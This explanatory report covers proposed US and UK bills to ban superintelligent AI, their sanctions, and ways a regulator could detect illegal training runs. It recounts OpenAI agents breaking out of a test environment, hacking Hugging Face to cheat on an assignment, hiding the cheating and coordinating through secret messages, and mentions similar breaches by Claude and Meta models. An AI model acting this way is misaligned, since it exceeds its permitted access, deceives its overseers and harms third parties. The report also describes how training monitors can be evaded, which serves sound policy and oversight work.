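# How a ban on advanced AI would be enforced: monitoring, capability removal, corporate dissolution and prison terms

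## What would be banned, and who proposes the ban?

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical form of AI that would outperform people at most intellectual work. In September 2026, lawmakers in the United States and the United Kingdom put forward bills that would make building it a crime. The US bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, comes from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. It would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to monitor AI systems throughout their life cycle, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, and enforce the ban, with company dissolution and prison as penalties. The UK bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, comes from the Labour MP Alex Sobel and the campaign group ControlAI. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links both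 bills to growing fear that powerful systems will escape human control.

### Models, weights and compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude. To make one, a developer starts with a program that contains billions of adjustable numbers, feeds it enormous quantities of text and other data, and has it predict what comes next. An algorithm adjusts the numbers after each batch to improve the predictions. The resulting numbers are the model's weights. They fit in a set of files, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, even without the developer's consent.

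Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The US bill sets a threshold of 10^25 operations. A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would take about 116 days to reach it. Compute suits a statute because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do. However, compute is hard for outsiders to count, and it doesn't directly measure a model's abilities.

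### The breach of Hugging Face

The US bill followed an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing a large group of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own using software tools, in an environment it believed was isolated. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts that the models broke out, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI later acknowledged that they had also accessed four other services.

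Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents hacked the firm to find answers for an assignment, and that they tried to hide the cheating while acknowledging to one another that it violated their supervisors' instructions. Nothing in the accounts suggests that they planned to seize power.

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September. In the announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's Senate office said that more than 1,000 agents had found their own way onto the internet, sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages and coordinated to break OpenAI's restrictions. The office quoted some of the July messages, including "We should obey collective", and criticised OpenAI for taking nearly two weeks to discover the breach. It also cited Anthropic, which had disclosed three cases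 in which its Claude models got into the systems of real organisations from test environments, and Meta, which had disclosed one case in which a misconfigured test let a model hack another company. All three developers had earlier promised to halt or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and the office accused them of doing nothing to honour that promise.

In Britain, by contrast, ControlAI already had a draft bill in May, before the breach. Sobel then used the breach to argue for the bill. He predicted in PoliticsHome that it would be the first of many such incidents. He called for a "kill switch", a power to shut down dangerous AI, but argued that it would not address the deeper problem of superintelligence.

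These incidents are good evidence that developers can lose control of their existing models, at least during tests. They are much weaker evidence about superintelligence, since none of the models involved was superintelligent. This distinction matters for the US bill because a good part of it concerns abilities well short of superintelligence.

### Two bans and a pause

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. The sponsors introduced it on 23 September with a press release, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints. Under the release's definition, a system is superintelligent if it "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" or if it could destroy or disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the federal government. Nobody could develop or deploy such a system, and the department would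 supervise the destruction of any that existed.

The bill would also ban systems that display "superintelligence precursor characteristics", abilities that its drafters treat as warning signs. Press accounts and the sponsors' own documents between them name six abilities of this kind:

- helping with the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons ("uplift")
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions
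- subverting shutdown commands
- conducting unauthorised cyberattacks
- developing new AI in place of human researchers

These capabilities come from different sources. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists weapons uplift, deception and self-modification under the bill's term. In their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar give shutdown subversion and cyberattacks as examples of the "dangerous capabilities" whose removal they expect the department to ensure. AI that develops AI comes from Casar, who told reporters that the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", meaning models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input, as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports.

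It is unclear how the precursor ban would operate. Casar presented it as a ban, but *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026), which draws on the sponsors' section-by-section summary, describes self-modification as a warning sign. Presumably the department would first detect such an ability and then have the developer remove it, which would fit both descriptions. Read strictly, however, the ban would cover systems that exist now. OpenAI's agents, for example, conducted an unauthorised cyberattack in July and hid what they were doing from their supervisors. The precursor ban may therefore be the first part of the bill to be enforced, long before anyone has to decide whether a machine is superintelligent.

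Stan reports that the temporary pause would cover the development of "advanced AI systems" (those trained using 10^25 or more operations), start at once, and end when the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call adds that developers would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. The pause would not cover smaller systems, and Casar stressed that the bill would not stop all AI; he hopes AI will bring medical breakthroughs. But the precursor ban depends on what a system can do, so it would seem to cover even a small model that could help design a pathogen.

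### "Match or exceed" against "exceeds"

Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. Their 3 September summary covered AI with capabilities that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The bill introduced on 23 September covered only AI that exceeds human performance across most domains.

The earlier wording, "match or exceed", put artificial general intelligence (AGI) under the permanent ban along with superintelligence, but the later wording, "exceeds", does not. Roll Call explains that AGI would equal human reasoning and superintelligence would surpass it. Suppose a developer built an AGI that performed as well as people across most domains, but no better. Under "match or exceed", the system would count as a superintelligence, its developer would be breaking the permanent ban, and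 the department would oversee its destruction. Under "exceeds", unless the system also met the disempowerment test, it would face only the precursor ban and, if its training took 10^25 operations or more, the pause.

The September 3 summary also covered systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level, but the September 23 press release has no such phrase. Press releases condense, so the bill itself may still include it. If it does not, a developer could comply by leaving out the last step of training, and whoever obtained the weights could add it later.

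Neither wording comes with an agreed test. Someone would have to decide which domains count, how many make up "most", and whether the human for comparison is an average adult, a competent professional or the best person alive. According to Westminster Brief, a British minister told the House of Lords that the definition of superintelligence is still under debate, as is whether anyone can achieve it. Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, wrote of "considerable debate and uncertainty" in a written answer of December 2025, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

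The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a separate bill pending in the US Senate, describes superintelligence partly by its ability to operate autonomously for long periods, according to LegiSletter's *S. 2938*. Sobel's kill-switch amendment uses different criteria, which ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* sets out as compromising national security, escaping oversight and upsetting international stability.

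A supporter of the US bill could answer that Congress often legislates in broad terms and leaves an agency to work out the measurements, and that a department with scientific advisers is the right body to do so. That is a fair answer for a licensing rule but a weaker one for a crime, because defendants can argue in court that the law is too vague. The bill forbids developing a superintelligence as well as using one, but a performance test needs a working system, so a developer might learn that it had broken the law only after doing so. The disempowerment test is even harder to apply beforehand, since nobody can safely check whether a machine is able to overthrow a government. In practice, enforcement would have to rely mainly on the compute threshold and the precursor characteristics to stop anyone in time.

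### The British definition

ControlAI's May draft of the UK *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence without comparing it to human intelligence. Under the draft, a superintelligence is an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities", which are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes almost the same definition from the bill that Sobel introduced in September.

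The British definition gives different results from the US performance test. It would allow a model that outdid every living mathematician but could not threaten the state, and it might cover a specialised hacking system that could paralyse military and police networks, even if that system could do little else. The British wording is closer to the harm the ban is meant to prevent, and courts would not have to settle what counts as an average adult or most domains. Testing is still a problem, because someone must judge whether a system "can" neutralise the armed forces, ideally before it has done so. "Circumvent" is also a broad verb, so the definition relies on the requirement of serious damage to national security to exclude ordinary criminal software.

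ControlAI's draft sorts the warning signs into three groups:

- **Precursor resources** are the inputs, above all compute. The draft means by this the capacity of specialised AI hardware, so ministers would track who supplies chips and computing power to whom. It contains no counterpart to the American line at 10^25 operations.
- **Precursor skills** are cyberattack, manipulation of people, acquisition of money, and development of high-risk technology such as weapons. A system has such a skill only if it can exercise it "independently", with no meaningful human control over the important steps. Developers would have to take prescribed precautions against improving these skills.
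- **Precursor accelerants** are research goals that would bring superintelligence closer. The draft names automated AI research and development, and makes pursuing it intentionally an offence in its own right.

The American list has no equivalent of the British independence condition. As Roll Call describes the US bill, a chatbot that helps a human chemist design a weapon has a precursor characteristic. The same chatbot may not have the corresponding British skill, because the chemist directs the work.

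### Where the bills stand

Sobel was due to present the British bill on 8 September, a day after ControlAI published it. The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped draft it, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. It is a private member's bill, brought by a backbencher without the government. Such bills usually serve to raise awareness and have little chance of becoming law, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The government will not back this one, though it is exploring narrower measures on national security risks, Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 125 UK lawmakers support ControlAI's campaign, but they had endorsed recognising superintelligence as a security threat, which is a much weaker commitment than supporting a criminal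 ban.

Sanders had already tried a different approach in March with the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards. That bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Several AI company employees endorsed his September bill in an Associated Press report, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. They included an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer, who spoke only for himself. According to the same report, the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a sympathetic group, praised the sponsors in Roll Call but called for "a more measured approach".

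The midterm elections of 3 November improved the bill's chances, though by less than the headlines suggest. Associated Press' *Democrats win the US House and Senate* reported that Democrats won both chambers. They took at least 54 seats in the Senate and about 255 in the House, the latter an estimate cited by Mesa (2026) in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*. Sanders and Casar had said that the bill should be a top priority if this happened. But President Trump, who told the United Nations in September that he would encourage superintelligence and not rein it in, has vowed to veto Democratic legislation. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Most bills also need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate. A Democratic majority doesn't guarantee a majority for this bill either,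 since the new members range from democratic socialists to moderates who won in states that Trump had carried.

The new majority will not vote on this bill, because Republicans keep control until the next Congress convenes in January (The Indian Express, *US midterm election results 2026*, 2026), and every bill that has not become law lapses when the 119th Congress ends that month. Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce it, and they could change the definition of superintelligence again.

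## Which sanctions have been proposed?

The US bill's penalties include the forced closure of companies and up to 20 years in prison, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026), a Hong Kong news report. The main AI laws in Europe, California and New York rely mostly on fines. HK01 also reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who sponsored the House version of the bill, called on 4 November for her party to open the new Congress with a pause on advanced AI.

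In the press release that Orlando Advocate reprints, Sanders and Casar apply the US penalties to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pause or the bans. A developer who secretly trained an advanced AI system during the pause would risk the same maximum penalty as one who built a superintelligence. The same would presumably be true of a developer who split a training run into parts to keep each below 10^25 operations.

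Accounts differ on which acts the bill forbids. The sponsors' release mentions developing and deploying a superintelligence. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) adds acquiring and distributing one, and HK01 adds owning and funding one. If HK01 is right about funding, the ban could also apply to investors.

### Fines

Tom's Guide reports that individuals who violate the US bill could face fines, but gives no amount. The sponsors' release mentions no fines for individuals or companies. Existing laws are much more specific.

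The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, ties fines to a company's worldwide annual turnover. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider intentionally or negligently breaks its duties. Under Article 99, the maximum rises to 7% or €35 million for practices that the Act prohibits, such as social scoring. National authorities impose most of these fines.

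The Act gives providers of the most powerful models extra duties to assess and reduce serious risks. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, almost exactly the threshold for the pause in the US bill. A training run above both thresholds would require additional safety work in Europe and would be prohibited in the United States during the pause.

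Two American states have chosen smaller fines. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets the state attorney general sue large developers for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to publish a required safety document, making a false statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report a serious incident, and not following the developer's own published safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature first passed maximums of $10 million and $30 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down. Neither law limits how powerful a model may be.

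### Daily fines

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat), would fine violators at least $1 million a day. The European and state laws instead set a maximum fine.

The fine supports a testing programme at the Department of Energy. According to the bill-tracking site LegisTrack, developers of advanced systems would have to take part and hand over their code, training data, weights and model architecture on request. The programme would measure the likelihood of serious incidents and would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. A 2026 draft bill from the office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, includes an evaluation programme of the same name, and would also require participation and penalise refusal.

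A daily fine suits this kind of duty because the developer can stop the fine by handing over the material. It suits a ban less well, because fining a developer that has already built a forbidden system doesn't make the system safer. The government also needs some way to act on the model itself. S. 2938 leaves that problem for later. According to LegisTrack, the results would help Congress consider broader oversight, including national intervention if AI approached superintelligence.

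### Orders against a model

Tom's Guide reports that under the US bill, the department could order a company to disconnect a potentially dangerous system from the internet, modify it, or make it inoperative. The order would be based on the danger the system poses, so the department would presumably not have to prove that anyone was at fault. This makes an order the quickest of the sanctions and the only one that could plausibly stop an incident already under way.

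The three orders differ in how much of a model's ability they remove. A disconnected model keeps all its abilities, and its developer can reconnect it. A modified model stays in use without the dangerous ability, if the modification works. An inoperative model no longer runs, but an order to the developer doesn't affect copies of the weights elsewhere. The department would also have to learn of the danger before giving any order, and even OpenAI was slow to notice what its own agents had done to Hugging Face.

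The European Commission has a milder version of this power. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a provider that doesn't comply. In Britain, Sobel's kill-switch amendment would serve a similar purpose.

### Loss of the operating charter

HK01 reports that a company that broke the law could lose its permission to operate, presumably the charter it would need for advanced AI once the pause ended. This sanction would be more severe for companies that do little besides AI. OpenAI or Anthropic would lose most of its business, while Google could still sell advertising.

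The department also could not revoke charters at first, because companies would not hold any during the pause. It would have to rely on orders and the heavier penalties below to deal with early violations.

New York legislators have considered Assembly bill A3356, the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act, which would require a state licence for high-risk advanced AI systems. As under the US bill, developers would need permission in advance, and the regulator could refuse or withdraw it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act instead let developers go ahead without permission and hold them liable afterwards for what they fail to disclose.

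### Forfeiture

A company could also lose its property. Tom's Guide reports that forfeiture would cover intellectual property and assets "associated with violations", while HK01 mentions only assets. The phrase "associated with violations" would most naturally cover the training code, weights and chips used for a forbidden training run, but not an unrelated office building.

But many developers rent their chips from cloud companies. If a developer used rented chips for a forbidden training run, the government would have to decide whether the cloud company should lose them. Federal forfeiture law generally protects owners who did not know of the offence, but it is unclear whether the US bill would do so. Putting the chips at risk would give cloud companies a strong reason to check what their customers were training, but it would also punish some companies whose customers had lied to them.

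Forfeiture could also leave the government with a dangerous system. If a court ordered the forfeiture of a lesser model than a superintelligence, such as one that could help design a pathogen, the government would have to guard the weights or destroy them. This problem should not arise with a superintelligence, because the department would supervise its destruction.

### A ten-year bar from the industry

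HK01 reports that employees who do not make decisions would be barred from the industry for 10 years if they broke the law. Neither the sponsors' release nor Tom's Guide mentions this penalty, and HK01 does not specify whether a court or the department would impose it.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission can bar people from working in the securities industry. These bars work partly because firms in the industry must register, which gives them a reason to check whom they hire. Chartered AI developers could make the same checks, but the boundary of the AI industry would be harder to draw because banks, hospitals and most software companies now employ people who work on AI. A bar that covered only chartered companies would leave an engineer plenty of other work, while a broader ten-year bar could end a career because machine learning changes so much in that time.

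The bar seems to reflect a judgement that an engineer who follows instructions is less responsible than the executive who approved the project, because the engineer has less control over it. But it fits oddly with the prison terms, which according to Tom's Guide would apply to certain company decision-makers and to "unaffiliated individuals" who violate the law recklessly. Suppose an engineer at a large developer and a hobbyist with leaked weights both gave a model a forbidden ability, and both ignored the risk. The engineer would be barred from the industry, while the hobbyist would face up to 20 years in prison, even if the engineer's model was far more powerful.

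This may be justifiable, because a hobbyist has no employer for the government to dissolve and no superior to hold responsible, so criminal law may be the only deterrent. It is still a strange place to draw the line, and a reintroduced bill could fix this by letting courts consider how much control a person had over the work.

### Dissolution and prison

Sanders and Casar call the harshest penalty for companies the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk describes it as a legal action that would force a company to dissolve, cancel its charter and permanently stop doing business. The charter is the state government document that creates the corporation, so Google, for example, would lose its advertising business as well as the department's permission to work on advanced AI. Because corporations are normally created under state law, it is not obvious which federal body could dissolve one.

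The sponsors write in their release that entities "shall be subject to" dissolution. Lawyers often use this phrase for a penalty that a court may impose but doesn't have to, though it can sound as if dissolution is automatic. If it were automatic, a developer that slightly exceeded 10^25 operations by mistake during the pause would cease to exist, whereas a court with discretion could choose forfeiture or the loss of the operating charter instead.

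The maximum proposed penalty for individuals is 20 years in prison, which the sponsors describe as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Only a criminal court could impose it. The Los Angeles Times reports that the maximum would apply "in some cases", which is consistent with Tom's Guide, whose list of people who could go to prison omits ordinary employees.

ControlAI's draft British bill also relies on criminal law, but its offence of pursuing automated AI research requires intention. That makes the offence narrower than the American one, at least in the state of mind required. A US executive could go to prison for consciously disregarding a serious risk, even if she hoped the forbidden ability would never appear. British prosecutors would have to show that an executive meant to automate AI research, which may be easy, since several developers have announced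 that goal.

### The sanctions compared

| Measure | Legal status | Main triggers | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bill | In committee; lapses in January 2027 | Superintelligence, precursor characteristics, breach of the pause | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution; forfeiture; loss of operating charter; reported 10-year industry bar |
| UK bill | Private member's bill without government support | Work towards superintelligence, including intentional pursuit of automated AI research | Criminal conviction |
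| S. 2938 | Pending in the US Senate; lapses in January 2027 | Refusal to take part in federal evaluation | At least $1 million a day |
| New York A3356 | Introduced in the State Assembly | Operating a high-risk advanced system without a licence | Refusal or loss of the licence |
| EU AI Act | In force; Commission fines on general-purpose models since August 2026 | Breach of a provider's duties; prohibited practices | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; up to 7% or €35 million for prohibited practices |
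| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Missing or false disclosures, unreported incidents, breach of the developer's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 | Missing reports, false statements | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

The three enacted laws mostly punish a developer for how it behaves: what it discloses, how it manages risk, and what it uses AI for. A company can comply with all three while building a more powerful model every year. The US bill would punish a developer for what its model can do, which is a bigger departure from existing law than the length of the prison terms. A developer that built a superintelligence could not defend itself by showing that it had kept careful records.

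### Earlier proposals for prison terms

Prison terms for AI development had been discussed in Washington for more than two years when Sanders and Casar announced their bill. In March 2024 Gladstone AI published an action plan commissioned by the State Department, though the plan did not represent the government's views. It recommended that Congress outlaw training above a set level of compute, and that the authorities urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail for violators. A month later the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, released a model bill that would create a new federal agency, a permit system and criminal liability. In January 2025 Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which would ban trade in AI technology with China and joint research with Chinese institutions.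 Individuals who broke that ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

The 20-year maximum isn't new, and neither is the combination of a dedicated agency with criminal penalties. But Hawley's 2025 bill applies only to work with certain foreign partners, so it wouldn't limit what an American company could build alone. The Center for AI Policy's permits would have let developers build very capable systems if they satisfied the agency that the systems were safe. The US bill would similarly allow advanced AI under an operating charter, but it would ban superintelligence no matter how good a company's safety case was.

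## How would a regulator find out who is training an advanced model?

After the pause, the department would learn of most training runs from developers, who would have to submit plans before starting, according to Roll Call. During the pause nobody would submit a plan, because every run of 10^25 operations or more would be illegal. The department would have to find violators through their chips, buildings, electricity use and cloud bills, and through people who know about the run.

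In their September summary, Sanders and Casar don't explain how a regulator would find out who is training an advanced model. They mention no chip registry, inspections or whistleblower protections. Researchers have proposed all of these, mostly with an international treaty in mind, and have begun testing some.

### A training run at the threshold

Suppose a developer has 10,000 AI chips, each performing 4×10^14 useful operations a second. (This is well below the advertised maximum for a modern chip because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.) Together, the 10,000 chips perform 4×10^18 operations a second and reach 10^25 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. If each chip needs 1.4 kW, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the site draws about 14 MW.

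That is small by current standards. The research group Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026, at about 946 MW. If it used the same chips and devoted the whole site to a single run, Colossus 2 would reach 10^25 operations in about ten hours. It could also reach that total in a month using 1.5% of its power, while the rest of the site served customers.

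The run is also fairly cheap. It takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, or about $14 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. A medium-sized company could afford that without owning any chips, so a regulator can't watch only the firms that build giant data centres.

### Chip purchases

The chip supply is probably the best place to start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates chip tracking as more promising than a search for hidden data centres, partly because few companies make the chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that chip factories depend on a few suppliers for memory and for the machines that print circuits. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence, but he is frank about how enforcement could fail.

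A chip registry would work like a vehicle register. The manufacturer would record each chip's serial number and buyer, and owners would report every resale, move and disposal. Inspectors could then compare the register with the chips they found in a data centre. ControlAI's draft British bill would similarly have ministers track the supply of chips.

The registry would work much better for new chips, which Barnett expects to be considerably easier to track than chips already sold. Smuggled chips may have no formal records at all. Even small gaps in the registry would matter, because a developer with 1,000 unregistered chips could complete the run above in about nine and a half months.

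Location verification would help detect chips that leave their registered site. A chip would exchange timed signals with a trusted server. Because signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km a second, a reply within 10 milliseconds would show that the chip was no more than about 1,000 km from the server. Barnett proposes that new chips should have to prove their location in order to work, since an owner could otherwise switch the check off before moving them. This requirement wouldn't cover chips already in use. Location verification also wouldn't reveal what a chip was doing, so a developer could still run an illegal job at a registered site.

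### Construction and power

Large data centres are hard to hide. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they are visible in satellite images, and one with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that infrared images can show their waste heat, and that the records of companies that supply specialised equipment can also help locate them. The moratorium that Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March would rely on the same visibility, but would stop construction altogether.

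A 14 MW site is harder to identify, because many factories use that much electricity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* considers sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter, in case someone has secretly turned one into a data centre. Smelters already have the power connections a data centre needs, so converting one would not require a conspicuous new power line.

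Inspections can settle many of these doubts. A large data centre is easy to recognise from the inside by its racks and cooling equipment. Inspectors can count the chips, look for hidden rooms, and install cameras that would show whether anyone later removed or tampered with the chips. But they need a reason to visit a particular building, and in the United States they would usually need a warrant if the owner refused entry.

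Barnett suggests placing resident inspectors at known sites, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at American nuclear power plants. This seems feasible for a few dozen large data centres but would be very expensive for thousands of small ones.

### Cloud contracts

Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour, so their bills record who used how many and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes using these records to work out whether a customer could have trained a model above a given size. A customer who rents thousands of chips with very fast connections between them is much more likely to be training a large model than one who rents the same number without those connections. The cloud company could also ask customers to declare what they are running and investigate if the declaration didn't match the bill.

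None of this requires new technology. In six interviews for the paper, cloud providers said they often already collect such data to improve their services. The law would have to make them verify who their customers are, as banks do, and report large jobs to the department.

Customers could respond by splitting the work among several cloud companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to breaking up bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks. If a developer rented 2,000 chips from each of five companies for 29 days, each company would see only a fifth of the 10^25 operations. The department could add up the parts if all five companies reported to it and the developer used the same name with each. Shell companies would make this harder, so the reports should name each customer's real owners. A foreign cloud company might not report.

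### Watching the run

Chips, power and bills can show that someone could be training a large model, but can't confirm it, because the same equipment is also used for inference, which means running finished models for customers. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed as unsolved the problem of telling training from inference without reading customers' data, when some customers try to disguise their workloads.

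Rahman and Tajdari (2026) have since made good progress in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Their system takes nine readings from each chip every second, including power, temperature and memory use, without accessing the model or its data. To distinguish training a model from running one, it relies on a difference in computation. Training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as processing it alone, because the chip must also calculate how to adjust the weights.

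Across about 1,400 test runs on nine types of NVIDIA chip, the system distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. The researchers then invented ways to disguise training. In the hardest cases, where the evader had studied an earlier version of the system and used a trick that was new to it, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%. The system did best against training spread over several chips. This is encouraging because a run above the threshold needs thousands of chips, but the largest machines in the experiment had only eight.

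These results hold only if the readings are genuine. A developer that owns its data centre could feed the detector false readings, unless the chips had tamper-resistant hardware to protect and sign the data. Barnett warns that monitoring hardware must still advance beyond prototypes to withstand attacks by states. Cloud companies are closer to being able to use the method, because their customers don't control the machines.

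False alarms would also be a nuisance. In the tests, the system wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips used only to answer customers' questions would have about 300 chips flagged at any time. The department would have to look for large groups of chips that were flagged together for days, as should happen in a real training run.

A regulator could also monitor a building's electricity use, without having to trust the chips inside. Training repeats the same cycle of calculations, which can give the power draw a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector for this pattern, set to a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the department checked 500 buildings once a day, it would get about five false alarms daily.

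That alarm level comes from simulated power records. A real regulator would need records from periods known to be free of training, or artificial records built from the ones it had. The simulations also include operators who vary the timing of the calculations or mix training with other work, so that training accounts for between 20% and 90% of the load. A threshold run spread over a month at Colossus 2 would account for only 1.5%. Power monitoring therefore looks more useful for a building devoted mainly to training than for a small illegal job at a giant site.

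### After the run

Most of the evidence disappears once training ends. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A developer may need 10,000 chips or more to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. Training also leaves many copies of the weights, since developers save them repeatedly in case something goes wrong.

The department could require developers to report where they keep the weights and to log everyone who gains access to them. Those records would help after a theft from an honest company. They wouldn't reveal a copy that an employee made before the logging began, or one that the developer chose not to report. So the department would have to catch most violators before or during training, which takes weeks or months.

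### How the threshold ages

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer will need a ninth of the compute after two years, or about 1.1×10^24 operations. The 10,000 chips in the example would then finish in a little over three days, and the run would be legal under the pause because it used far fewer than 10^25 operations.

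Three is the low end of the range Barnett cites, which goes up to 60. The table shows how many chips a developer would need to match today's 10^25-operation model in 29 days.

| Years from now | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows 60-fold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
| 1 | about 3,300 chips | about 170 chips |
| 2 | about 1,100 chips | 3 chips |
| 4 | about 120 chips | 1 chip, for about half an hour |

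The last figure is so extreme that the 60-fold rate surely can't continue for four years. But even at the low rate, the developer's power use would drop from 14 MW to about 170 kW in that time, and satellites and power meters would be of little use. Congress could let the department lower the threshold every year. It could also restrict research that makes training more efficient, which Barnett thinks governments would probably have to do to hold back AI for more than a few months. Restricting research would mean policing what scientists study and publish, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

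A fixed threshold also captures more companies as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, assuming that nobody paused. The paper also considered a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date, which would capture only about 14 to 16 models a year. This would suit a regulator with a small staff but would work poorly for a ban, because the threshold would rise with the largest run while smaller runs became more capable.

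### Which operations count?

Developers now train a model in stages. After the initial training, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. They may also fine-tune the model by training it further on a narrower set of examples. The EU AI Act counts cumulative compute, and its recitals include synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the total. Stan mentions no such rule for the American threshold.

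A project's legality could depend on whether the rule counts earlier training by someone else. Suppose a company downloads a model that another developer trained with 8×10^24 operations, and adds 3×10^24 operations of reinforcement learning. The combined total of 1.1×10^25 is over the threshold, but the company's own training is well under it.

If a rule counted all earlier training, a hospital that spent even a few hours fine-tuning an open model already trained with more than 10^25 operations might count as developing an advanced AI system during the pause. A sensible rule would probably count all earlier training but exempt small modifications, unless they added a precursor characteristic.

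Distillation is another way around the threshold. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", which gives the student much of the teacher's ability for far less compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes a developer that trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only a student trained below the threshold. The US pause would cover the teacher because it applies to development as well as sales, but the department would still have to find the unreleased model. If the teacher existed before the pause, a new student might be legal.

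The compute used to run a model is harder to fit into the rule. Many models do better on difficult problems when they use more compute on each answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a developer could use this to make a model below a training threshold as powerful as one above it, though many techniques stop helping beyond a certain amount of compute. The paper suggests a second, lower threshold for models given extra training to make good use of long computation.

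According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing compute threshold attaches any duty to inference. A practical reason is that nobody knows in advance how long future users will run a model. Still, because of this gap, the 10^25 FLOP threshold works best as a trigger for closer examination, and capability tests are needed to determine whether a smaller model is dangerous.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal things that no instrument would detect, such as an unreported teacher model or a plan to split a run among shell companies. Barnett recommends legal protection for whistleblowers, mandatory reporting, and interviews with staff. He also thinks that only a fairly small number of researchers can meaningfully advance the most capable models, so others might notice if several of them disappeared to join a secret project.

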